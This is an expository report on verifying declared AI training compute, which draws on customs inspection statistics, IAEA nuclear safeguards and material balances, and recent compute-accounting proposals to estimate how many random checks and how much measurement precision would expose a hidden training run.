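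The National Cargo Bureau, a U.S. non-profit that surveys cargo, separated misdeclaration from other failures more clearly when it inspected 500 containers for four shipping companies. According to *Container inspections reveal misdeclared cargo, poor stowage*, 55 percent of the containers failed, but among those with dangerous goods, inspectors found misdeclared cargo in only 8 percent of imports and 5 percent of exports. The lower figures are the relevant ones for false declarations, but they may not hold for other cargo because each company had its own method of choosing containers. The Bureau's *NCB Container Inspections Safety Initiative* (2024) announced a second campaign to find out how prevalent the problem remained, which would require choosing containers at random.

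### How importers respond to taxes and inspections

Without random checks, researchers can sometimes estimate false declarations by comparing what two parties reported about the same goods. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2003) compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to mainland China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Delays and clerical errors can make the two figures differ, but there is no obvious reason for them to cause larger gaps where taxes are higher.

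The gaps grew with the tax rate: evasion rose by about 3 percent for each additional percentage point of tax. Fisman and Wei also found signs that importers declared highly taxed goods as similar products with lower taxes. According to NBER's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2002), which summarizes an earlier version of their paper, evasion rose so sharply at tax rates above the median of 34 percent that raising a tax might reduce revenue.

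The method estimates evasion for a whole product and cannot identify the importers who lied, but it does show that knowing who gains from lying helps inspectors decide where to look. In compute reporting, a developer gains most from a small lie if its true total is slightly above a threshold. An inspectorate should therefore look closely at totals declared just below 10²⁵ FLOP. In the EU, it would have to request the documentation of models whose developers never notified it.

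Stricter inspection can also fail to reduce evasion if importers can switch to another method. In the Philippines, private firms inspected imports from nine Asian countries before the goods left those countries. The rules exempted shipments with a declared value below $5,000, so importers split large consignments or understated their value. In 1990, the government lowered the limit without warning, to $2,500 in May and $500 in November.

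In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) compared imports from the nine countries with imports from all others, which did not need these inspections. This comparison removes changes that affected all Philippine imports equally. Goods could avoid the inspections by entering through export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could import materials duty-free. People in the Philippines told Yang that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market.

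| Share of import value | Nine countries, before | Nine countries, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments of $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

Yang estimated by regression that the reform reduced the share of small shipments by 1.7 percentage points and increased the share going to the zones by 2.7 points. Yang could not reject that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. Some of the shift may have been legal, since a manufacturer could have moved its factory into a zone. But the shift was larger for products with higher tariffs, which suggests that importers were trying to avoid duty and not just the inconvenience of inspection.

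Yang explains the shift with a simple model of an importer's choice:

**gain from smuggling = D × s − c × s² − F**

D is the duty on all the importer's goods, and s is the share it smuggles. c measures how fast risks and other costs grow as the importer smuggles more, and F is the cost of setting up the method. The importer's gain is largest at s = D/(2c), where it equals D²/(4c) − F.

Suppose an importer owes $100,000 in duty and can smuggle either by splitting shipments or by using a duty-free zone. Splitting shipments has no set-up cost and a c of $100,000, so the importer would smuggle half its goods and gain $25,000. The zone costs $20,000 to set up but has a c of only $62,500, so the importer would smuggle 80 percent and gain $20,000 after the set-up cost. The importer therefore splits shipments. If new inspections double c for split shipments, the gain from splitting falls to $12,500,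 and the importer moves to the zone and smuggles 80 percent of its goods instead of 50 percent.

A smaller importer that owes $50,000 would lose money in the zone, so it keeps splitting shipments, and it reduces the share it smuggles from 25 percent to 12.5 percent. The inspections thus deter small offenders, but the large one smuggles more than before.

An undeclared data centre resembles the duty-free zone in this model because it costs a lot to set up but then exposes the developer to few checks. Closer inspection of declared sites could deter developers from hiding small runs but push a developer with a very large run towards a secret site.

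Offenders can also move between inspectorates. The Brussels Times' *Only 82 per million products entering EU are checked for compliance* reports that the European Commission would not name the member state that checks the fewest products, because dishonest traders would divert their goods there.

### When inspectors manipulate the selection

Random selection also protects against dishonest inspectors, as long as nobody can interfere with the draw. In Madagascar, brokers file customs declarations for importers. The customs software is supposed to assign each declaration to the inspector on duty who has the fewest waiting, so brokers should have no influence over who handles theirs.

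Chalendard and colleagues tested whether declarations at Toamasina were assigned to inspectors at random. If they were, an inspector who handles 6 percent of all declarations in a half-year should handle about 6 percent of each broker's, or about ten for a typical broker with 173 declarations. Chance might raise that number to 14, but is very unlikely to raise it to 60. The researchers simulated random assignment thousands of times and marked the pairs of inspectors and brokers that met far more often than chance would explain.

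About 10 percent of declarations went to an inspector with such a link to the broker. These declarations had a higher risk of tax evasion than others, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. The researchers estimated that without the excess contact, average revenue from these declarations would have been 26 percent higher and the port's total revenue 3 percent higher. Two inspectors accounted for 55 percent of the losses in any given half-year. The researchers did not observe bribes directly, but they argue that brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to get their preferred inspector.

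The most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because they had arranged to receive the most valuable declarations, so a simple performance review would have missed them.

In November 2017, customs handed the assignment to an outside company, GasyNet, which made the random draw with its software. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared. They returned a few months later because customs IT staff were switching off, for short periods, the trigger that sent new declarations to GasyNet. In all, 7.2 percent of import declarations never entered the draw. GasyNet discovered this by comparing its daily list of declarations with the list of those that had cleared customs.

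Better risk information alone does not solve this problem. In a randomised trial in Madagascar, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that giving inspectors better information helped curb fraud, but that corruption seemed to weaken the effect. A compute inspectorate would have few officers dealing repeatedly with a few very rich developers, similar to the situation that made collusion easy at Toamasina. It could let an outside body draw the sample, but it would also have to make sure that every record entered the draw.

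### How many checks are enough

Suppose the developer in the 90-day example has to account for all 216 million accelerator-hours and divides them into 10,000 equal records. Each record covers 21,600 accelerator-hours, equivalent to 900 chips running for one day. A hidden 10²⁵ run fills about 320 records, and a hidden 10²⁶ run fills about 3,200. The developer labels the hidden run's records as inference.

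Let *f* be the share of records that are false and *d* the chance that a check exposes a false record. A single random check picks a false record with probability f and exposes it with probability d, so it succeeds with probability f × d and fails with probability 1 − f × d. If the checks are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − f × d)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

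**detection probability = 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ**

To reach 95 percent, inspectors need enough checks to bring the chance of total failure down to 5 percent:

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f × d)**

With f = 0.032 and d = 1, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0325, or about 92.

| Hidden run | False share of records | Checks needed if every check works | Checks needed if half of them work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2% | About 92 | About 186 |
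| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32% | 8 | 18 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the total number of records. Ninety-two checks would work equally well if the developer had divided its hours into a million records, as long as 3.2 percent were false. A compute inspectorate could therefore succeed with far fewer checks than customs. A customs authority wants to stop every dangerous parcel, and each parcel may be the only one its sender ever ships. A training run fills hundreds of records, and inspectors need to expose only one of them to start an investigation.

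The number of checks depends on the developer's size. When f × d is small, n is roughly 3 divided by f × d. If the developer had a million accelerators instead of 100,000, a 10²⁵ run would take up only 0.32 percent of their hours, and inspectors would need about 935 checks. A fixed threshold therefore requires more checks to enforce as clusters grow.

At 92 checks per account, ten developers that each filed quarterly would require 3,680 checks a year, more than 100 for each of the 36 people in the unit that enforces the EU's rules. Many checks would produce a discrepancy with an innocent explanation. If AI records had faults as often as inspected cargo, 92 checks would find about ten faults, and the inspectors would have to resolve them all.

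The formula also depends on the records being the same size. If the developer could write one record for 6.9 million accelerator-hours and thousands of tiny ones, it would put the whole hidden run in the large record, and a random draw of records would almost certainly miss it. Inspectors can prevent this by drawing accelerator-hours at random and checking the records that contain them. A record with a thousand times as many hours is then a thousand times as likely to be drawn, and f becomes the share of hours in false records.

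It is harder to make sure that the checks are independent. If d is one half because half the logs are too patchy to settle the matter, each check is a separate chance of detection, and 186 are enough. But d might instead be one half because the developer has forged its logs with a single method that has an even chance of passing the inspectors' test. If one forged log passes, the others will too, so the detection probability stays at 50 percent even if the inspectors check all 10,000 records. Adding a second kind of test, based on evidence that the developer does not control, would raise the detection probability more than another thousand checks of the same kind.

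### Secret selection and fixed records

All these numbers assume that the developer does not know which records the inspectors will choose. If it did, it could make those 92 records honest and hide the run in the rest of the 10,000. It could do the same if it could rewrite records after the draw.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses both problems for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt an AI model. The company divides the work into blocks and sends the customer a *hash* of the data at the edges of each block as the work proceeds. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The customer receives no confidential data but would notice if the company later altered its records. The customer then chooses some blocks for a secure processor to re-run.

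In one of their examples, the company has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten. The chance of detection is about 65 percent, which matches the formula above with f = 0.1 and d = 1. The company has to decide whether to cheat before it knows which blocks, or how many, the customer will check.

A careful cheat would tamper with as few blocks as possible. This can help a great deal when changing a handful of blocks is enough to corrupt a model. Someone hiding a large training run has less freedom, because the run uses a fixed number of accelerator-hours and the records have to cover them all.

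Jin and colleagues recommend checking after the work is finished wherever possible. If the customer starts earlier, the company can learn from the secure processor's activity how often the customer checks and which parts it prefers. An inspectorate also needs to collect evidence about a training run while the chips are still working, but it could do this separately from checking. The developer would submit hashes of its records every day, and the inspectorate would draw its sample only at the end of the quarter. The developer would have to keep the logs behind all 10,000 records until then.

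The draw also has to be beyond suspicion. If officials choose the records privately, the developer may fear harassment, and outsiders may fear a deal like those in Madagascar. One standard solution is for the developer and the inspectorate each to pick a secret number and exchange hashes of them. They then reveal the numbers and use the sum to select the records. Neither can steer the result, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's.

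Inspectors can combine this random draw with a targeted one. They might take 92 records at random and another 30 that look unusual, such as inference jobs that kept thousands of chips equally busy all night. Because the 92 are still drawn at random, the 95 percent figure holds even if the developer has learned what inspectors count as unusual.

A hash proves only that a record has not changed since the developer submitted it. A developer that enters a training run as inference on the first day can submit a valid hash of the false entry. Inspectors need other evidence of what the chips did to test the record, and the value of d depends on that evidence.

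### Runs that never enter the records

None of this helps if the developer leaves the run out altogether. Every record it files may then be true, in which case f is zero and the formula gives a detection probability of zero, even if inspectors check every record.

Customs officers use a second list to find missing entries. Carriers bound for the United States must send CBP a stow plan, which shows the position of each container on the ship. Officers can compare the plan with the cargo declarations to identify containers that appear on no declaration. GAO reports that Coast Guard staff at the national targeting centre often find such containers and alert the port, because nobody there knows what is inside. GasyNet's discovery in Madagascar also came from comparing two lists.

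For a declared data centre, the total of available accelerator-hours can serve as the second list. A developer that must account for every hour can hide an undeclared run only by filing false records, which a random sample can pick up. But the total covers only the chips that the inspectorate knows about, so a run in an undeclared building leaves no gap in the account, just as a boat at a private jetty appears on no stow plan.

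## Comparing declared with measured quantities in nuclear safeguards

A second list, such as a ship's stow plan, exposes a missing entry only if that list is accurate. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over customs officers and AI regulators because the uranium and plutonium stay on the site, where inspectors can measure the total themselves.

### What a state declares

Most states without nuclear weapons have a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the IAEA. The IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), requires a state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere. According to the IAEA, 182 of the 190 states under safeguards in 2024 had such an agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular materials and facilities,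 and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily place some of theirs under safeguards.

The state begins with an initial report of all its nuclear material, then keeps separate accounts for *material balance areas*, each a plant, or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* provides for three types of report. An inventory change report covers receipts, shipments and other changes. A physical inventory listing records what the operator found when it stopped to measure everything on hand, usually about once a year. A material balance report combines the two.

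The state also has to declare how each facility works, including its layout and the form, quantity and flow of the material inside. It must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build, so that the IAEA can plan its measurements before any uranium arrives. The agency uses the design to choose where to measure and to list the equipment that the plant could not run without. A safeguards tutorial from NTI, a U.S. non-profit, explains that inspectors then compare the design with the actual building to confirm that the information is correct and complete and that nobody has misused the plant.

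### How inspectors check the material

Inspectors first compare the operator's books with the state's reports. The next step depends on the form of the material. In its safeguards glossary (2022), the IAEA distinguishes individually identifiable *items*, such as fuel assemblies and drums, from *bulk material*, such as loose powder, liquid or gas. Inspectors count the items, read their serial numbers and pick some at random for a closer look. For bulk material, they weigh containers and take samples.

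Counting drums doesn't show whether they hold nuclear material or sand, so inspectors also test the contents. They distinguish three levels of falsification. In a *gross defect*, all or most of the declared material is missing from an item, and a handheld radiation detector will often reveal it. A *partial defect*, such as a fuel assembly in which dummies have replaced half the rods, requires a more precise instrument. In a *bias defect*, someone has taken a little from each of many items, and inspectors may need accurate weighing and laboratory analysis to detect it. Inspectors don't run the most demanding test on every item. One example in the glossary is a check of fresh fuel designed to have a 50 percent chance of detecting gross defects.

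Measuring everything again at each visit would take far too long, so inspectors try to keep earlier measurements valid. After verifying a drum, they can seal it. One long-used type of seal is a metal cap with random scratches on its inner surface, which the IAEA photographs in advance. An inspector later removes the cap, and a technician compares the scratches with the photograph to rule out a replacement. If the seal is genuine and intact, the earlier measurement still holds. Inspectors use cameras for a similar purpose where operators have to keep moving items, such as in a spent fuel pool.

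The IAEA calls the result *continuity of knowledge*. If it is lost, inspectors have to establish again how much material is there. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that this applies to the uranium at facilities that came under military attack in June 2025. War has caused a similar problem in Ukraine. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency could not verify some of the material Ukraine had declared, for reasons outside Ukraine's control, but found nothing that raised a proliferation concern.

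In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field checks in 191 states, verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). For 2022, the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* reports 14,066 days of field work and 230,754 "significant quantities" of material under safeguards. A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for one nuclear weapon, so there were about 16 weapons' worth of material for each day of inspection, which explains why the agency relies so heavily on seals.

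### The material balance

At the end of each period, the IAEA and the operator can put the measurements together:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 795 kg. It should have 55 kg left. If the operator finds 52 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

The closing stock of one year is also the opening stock of the next. An operator that hides a theft by overstating the closing stock must therefore keep overstating it in later years or explain the loss, so inspectors who miss the false figure one year may still detect it in a later one.

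At a power reactor the balance is simple, because the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count. If 200 assemblies should be in the pool and inspectors count 199, one is missing. In a plant that handles bulk material, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts is almost never exactly zero, even if everyone is honest. Scales and laboratory instruments have errors. A sample from a tank may differ slightly from the rest of the liquid. Powder settles in pipes and on the walls of equipment, and some plutonium leaves in waste that is hard to measure. The difference can even be negative, which means that more plutonium was measured than the records show.

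These amounts can be large even without theft. In 2003, Japan disclosed that its reprocessing plant at Tokai, which separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel, had a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium over about 25 years of operation, many times the amount needed for a bomb. After further study, the Japanese authorities reduced the figure to 59 kg, mainly because more plutonium had gone into the waste than they had estimated and some had decayed.

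Safeguards agreements therefore require the IAEA to state both the amount unaccounted for in each area and the limits of accuracy of that figure. The 3 kg in the example may be worrying or meaningless, depending on how accurately the plant can measure its material.

### How much matters, and how soon

Safeguards aim to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount at which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent of the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. Because only the uranium-235 counts, one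 significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

A *timeliness goal* is how quickly the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of that size. It depends on the *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
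| The same, as an oxide or other compound | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in spent fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs less than 8 kg of plutonium for a bomb, and the one dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg. The monthly detection goal is also hard to defend for plutonium metal. A Nonproliferation Policy Education Center paper on timely detection quotes IAEA guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time if the state already has the needed secret facilities, tested processes and non-nuclear parts. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the metal parts within ten days, nearly three weeks before the next monthly check. It would still need time to move the material and assemble the weapon, which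 the conversion time does not include.

The IAEA also adjusts its effort to what each state could do. It works out how a state might obtain one significant quantity and how long each route would take. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA checks shorter routes and those with more sensitive material more often and more intensively. By mid-2025, it had developed or updated plans on this basis for 45 states, and the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

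### When measurement error approaches a significant quantity

The plant in the example handled 800 kg of plutonium. Suppose the material arrives as liquid in 100 batches of 8 kg, and each measurement has a random error of 1 percent, or 0.08 kg. Random errors partly cancel, so over 100 batches they add up to only 0.08 × √100, or 0.8 kg.

Suppose the instrument is also miscalibrated by around 0.5 percent. This error has the same direction every time, so it doesn't cancel, and over the year it adds up to 4 kg. Combining it with the earlier 0.8 kg error gives √(0.8² + 4²), or about 4.1 kg. The plant ships its product as powder and measures it with different instruments, which have errors of the same size.

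| Part of the balance | Amount | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 50 kg | 1.0 kg |
| Receipts | 800 kg | 4.1 kg |
| Shipments | 795 kg | 4.1 kg |
| Closing stock | 52 kg | 1.0 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 kg | About 6 kg |

The last error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other four. With a standard error of 6 kg, an honest plant's result will fall between −6 and +6 kg in about two years out of three, so the 3 kg shortfall is unremarkable.

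It also means that inspectors could easily miss a theft. To accuse an honest plant no more than once in 20 years, they have to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 × 6, or about 10 kg. If someone takes 8 kg, a full significant quantity, the balance has only a 38 percent chance of raising the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold to 5 kg would raise that chance to about 69 percent, but an honest plant would set off the alarm about one year in five.

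To have a 95 percent chance of detection while keeping false alarms at 5 percent, inspectors need a loss of a certain size:

**smallest loss they can reliably detect ≈ 3.3 × standard error**

For this plant, that is about 20 kg. To detect 8 kg reliably, it would have to reduce its standard error to 2.4 kg.

More frequent balances make sudden thefts easier to detect. In one month the plant handles only about 67 kg, so the calibration error shrinks to about 0.3 kg each for receipts and shipments. The balance's standard error falls to about 1.5 kg, most of it from measuring the stocks, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would be obvious. But a thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram every month would have 8 kg after a year, and each month's loss would be less than half the standard error. The IAEA therefore has separate goals for detecting an abrupt diversion and one spread over the whole balance period.

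The problem is worse at larger plants because the calibration error grows in proportion to the material they handle. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, ten times as much as the plant in the example. With equally good instruments, the annual standard error would be about 57 kg, or seven significant quantities. The IAEA cannot rely on the annual balance alone at such a plant, so it adds cameras, frequent sampling and instruments that track the material as it moves.

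### North Korea, 1992

A material balance can also show no discrepancy when the declaration is false. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its initial report that May, it declared about 90 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated the plutonium in a single experiment in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon.

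Weighing the plutonium would only show that North Korea had the 90 grams it admitted to. Inspectors also took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from the separation, and wiped surfaces inside the plant to collect dust. A laboratory can determine the make-up of a particle smaller than a speck of dust from such wipes, according to Georgia Tech's account of the inspectors' tools.

Two results contradicted the declaration. One came from americium, an element that builds up in plutonium as it ages. The isotope plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.35 years and decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows how many years (*t*) have passed since the separation:

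**americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.35) − 1**

After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three years about 16. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, samples taken in 1992 should all have shown an age of about two years. Instead, they indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The other result was a mismatch between the plutonium and the waste. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor. A little plutonium always remains in the waste, and it should have the same mix as the plutonium that the operator extracted from that fuel. The mixes in North Korea's samples differed, so there had to be plutonium and waste that the inspectors had not seen.

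The samples could not show how much was missing. To estimate that, the IAEA wanted to examine more of the waste, since its volume and composition would indicate how much fuel the plant had processed. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites near the plant that seemed to store waste. North Korea replied that they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear work. In February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a *special inspection*, which a safeguards agreement allows if the agency finds the state's information inadequate.

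North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. In April the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, and in May the Council called on it to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but still did not open the two sites.

In 1994 North Korea destroyed another source of evidence. The reactor held about 8,000 fuel rods, and the IAEA wanted to set some aside because measurements could show whether they were the original load or replacements for earlier fuel. North Korea unloaded the rods quickly and without keeping track of their positions, so inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal postponed a full check of the initial report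 for years. It collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Laboratory analysis of tiny samples exposed the false declaration within months. It could not determine how much plutonium North Korea had, because the state controlled access to the rest of the evidence. U.S. intelligence agencies thought the undeclared plutonium might be enough for one or two weapons.

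### What carries over to computing

Accelerators are items in the IAEA's sense. They have serial numbers, inspectors can count them, and a seal on a rack can show that nobody has removed any. A developer could also disconnect chips that it says it isn't using and let inspectors seal them, which would be good evidence that those chips did no work. But a working chip has to stay connected, and neither a seal on the rack nor a camera in the aisle shows what the chip computes.

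The computation itself is more like bulk material, and the rule about errors applies to it directly. In the 90-day example with 100,000 accelerators, a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run takes up 3.2 percent of the accelerator-hours. To detect it reliably, inspectors need an account with a standard error below about 1 percent of the total. For a 10²⁶ run, 10 percent would be enough. If the developer had a million accelerators, detecting the smaller run would require a standard error below about 0.1 percent.

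Accounting in FLOP cannot meet the stricter standards, because even honest estimates of a single run can differ by a factor of 1.4 depending on the method. Accelerator-hours are a better unit because inspectors can calculate them without estimating utilisation. They count the chips and multiply by time, and both figures have little error.

Precise totals do not help, however, if the developer puts a training run under the wrong heading. The hours still add up, just as North Korea's 90 grams would have. Inspectors could measure the americium in a plutonium sample to learn when the plutonium had been separated, but a used accelerator contains no comparable trace of its past work.

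Accelerator-hours also differ from plutonium because nobody can store them. If a kilogram of plutonium is missing from a vault, an inspector can still find the shortfall a year later by measuring the stock and comparing it with the declared figure, but past computing leaves no stock to measure.

Inspectors of AI compute therefore have much less time than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA's one-month goal for detecting diverted plutonium is already longer than the time needed to turn plutonium metal into weapon components, but 100,000 accelerators can complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in just under three days. Weekly visits could miss the whole run, so measurement would have to be continuous.

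Under the nuclear rules on design information, the IAEA learns about a plant when the state decides to build it, in time to choose where to measure. An inspectorate for AI compute could prepare in the same way if a similar duty applied to data centres. Neither the EU nor California imposes one in its AI law, so a regulator that wanted to install meters would first have to find out which buildings to put them in.

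## Auditing a developer's compute account

Once a regulator knows which data centres a developer uses, an auditor can draw up a *compute account*, a record that assigns every accelerator-hour in a period to a use. It resembles a nuclear material balance without the opening and closing stock. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the method "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a registry of what its accelerators did, lets a verifier test the registry, and shows that too few unverified accelerator-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

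### Counting the hours

The audit starts with the chips. Inspectors can compare the serial numbers in the racks with purchase records and, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, install cameras to check that declared chips stay in the building. They also need to count chips at fairly small sites, because a developer might link several sites of about 5,000 chips each for one large run.

Multiplying the number of chips by the hours in the period gives the accelerator-hours available, 216 million in the 90-day example. The dates when chips entered service matter as much as the number of chips. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 chips arrived during the quarter, and the developer declares that they entered service 15 days later than they did. That removes 7.2 million accelerator-hours from the account, slightly more than a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs. Delivery notes and the installer's invoices could expose the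 false date.

The auditor then assigns the hours to uses. Large developers run scheduling software that decides which job gets which chips, so they should already have a log of when each job started and stopped. Whatever the auditor cannot assign is the remainder:

**unexplained hours = available hours − hours in declared uses − idle hours**

Idle hours need evidence too. Chips may be idle because they are spares, under repair or in new racks that the developer hasn't switched on, but a developer that can enter "idle" without proof can easily hide a run. Repair records and power meters help, since an idle chip draws far less electricity than a working one.

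The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it possible to verify both the amount of compute and its allocation, today or in the near future, though the amount is much easier to verify.

### How large a run fits in the remainder

Suppose 5 percent of the hours in the example remain unexplained. That is 10.8 million accelerator-hours, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. The auditor could rule out that those hours were used for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not that they were used for a smaller run above the EU threshold.

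The auditor should assume high utilisation here, because a developer with few hours to spare has good reason to use them efficiently. At 60 percent utilisation, the same hours provide 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers could double that to 4.7 × 10²⁵, which is still less than half of 10²⁶.

The remainder also excludes hours the developer put under a false heading. The auditor can set an upper limit on these by sampling. If 92 random checks find nothing false, and each check would have exposed a false record, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that less than about 3.2 percent of the declared hours are false. With the unexplained 5 percent, that makes roughly 8 percent of the account, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

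A developer could also use the unexplained hours quarter after quarter. Five percent of the cluster is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which would take about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. Few developers would want to wait that long for a model, but the Commission counts later training of the same model towards its total. An auditor who starts from zero each quarter would miss such a run, so the account should carry the unexplained hours forward.

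### The proposals of November 2026

No law yet requires an account of this kind, but researchers at the AI Futures Project have proposed one that developers could start voluntarily. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute among uses, and for outside auditors to check the reports. The proposal aims to slow AI development by letting companies prove that they have kept promises to use less compute for making their models more capable.

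Lifland divides the auditor's work into checking that the company uses the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and that it has no other compute. He argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs both checks, even one that doesn't mention compute, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break the rule.

A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how such a system might work. Each company would keep a database of all its computing jobs, recording the chip type, time and accelerator-hours for each, along with other details that would depend on the type of work.

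| Kind of work | Who ran it | Other information in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code, datasets, other jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the work feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | The internal access key | The same, plus any research jobs it launched |
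| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, tokens, transcript, and the work it monitors |

The entry on whether inference feeds into training would help auditors identify reinforcement learning. However, auditors would have no transcripts to read for some customers' jobs, because those customers have contracts under which the company doesn't retain their data.

The company would next convert the hours of different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100-equivalent hours. The conversion can change the result a great deal. If half of a company's chips are new, do 2.5 times as much work as the old ones, and are reserved for research, research uses 50 percent of the company's chip hours but 71 percent of its computing power. Dean and Larsen would therefore make companies publish their conversion ratios.

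Finally, AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they improved the company's AI capabilities. The table applies Dean and Larsen's example allocation to the 216 million hours and shows how much of each category a hidden 10²⁵ run would fill.

| Category | Share of compute | Accelerator-hours | Part that a 10²⁵ run would fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 138 million | 5% |
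| Serving customers | 19% | 41 million | 17% |
| Idle | 7% | 15 million | 46% |
| Other research | 4% | 8.6 million | 80% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 8.6 million | 80% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 4.3 million | Would not fit |

A large run would be hard to hide in one of the small categories because it would make up most of the work there, and even a few random checks would probably find it. It would be much easier to hide in capabilities research. A developer trying to avoid a compute threshold could truthfully report 64 percent for that category while recording one large run as hundreds of separate experiments. The published percentages wouldn't reveal this because they don't include a total for each model. To enforce a threshold, the auditor would have to group the jobs by the model they helped train, using the code, datasets and links between jobs in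 the log.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the allocation every two weeks. In the example, two weeks contain 33.6 million accelerator-hours, so a 10²⁵ run completed in that time would use 21 percent of the total, compared with 3.2 percent of the quarter's total. The developer could avoid this conspicuous jump by spreading the run over the whole quarter, but the run would then take much longer.

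Each disclosure would also explain how the company and the auditor reached the figures, estimate the error and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had not classified as capabilities research, drawn at random with odds proportional to the compute they used. A project that used a tenth of this group's compute would have a 96 percent chance of being included. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities research.

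Companies could begin by including the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires. Dean and Larsen want to move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They expect this change to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully to avoid signing something false. They acknowledge that executives could still lie, that staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge, and that a company could drift into favourable classifications without anyone intending to deceive.

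### What an error of 6 percent would mean

Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of their system. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is a projection for a proposed system, not a trial result. They also write that they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

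Six percent could mean different things, with different consequences for the example with 100,000 accelerators.

| If the 6% is | Accelerator-hours that could escape notice | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The most a developer could hide, as a share of capabilities research | 8.3 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The most a developer could hide, as a share of all compute | 13 million | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
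| A standard error, as a share of all compute | About 43 million | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

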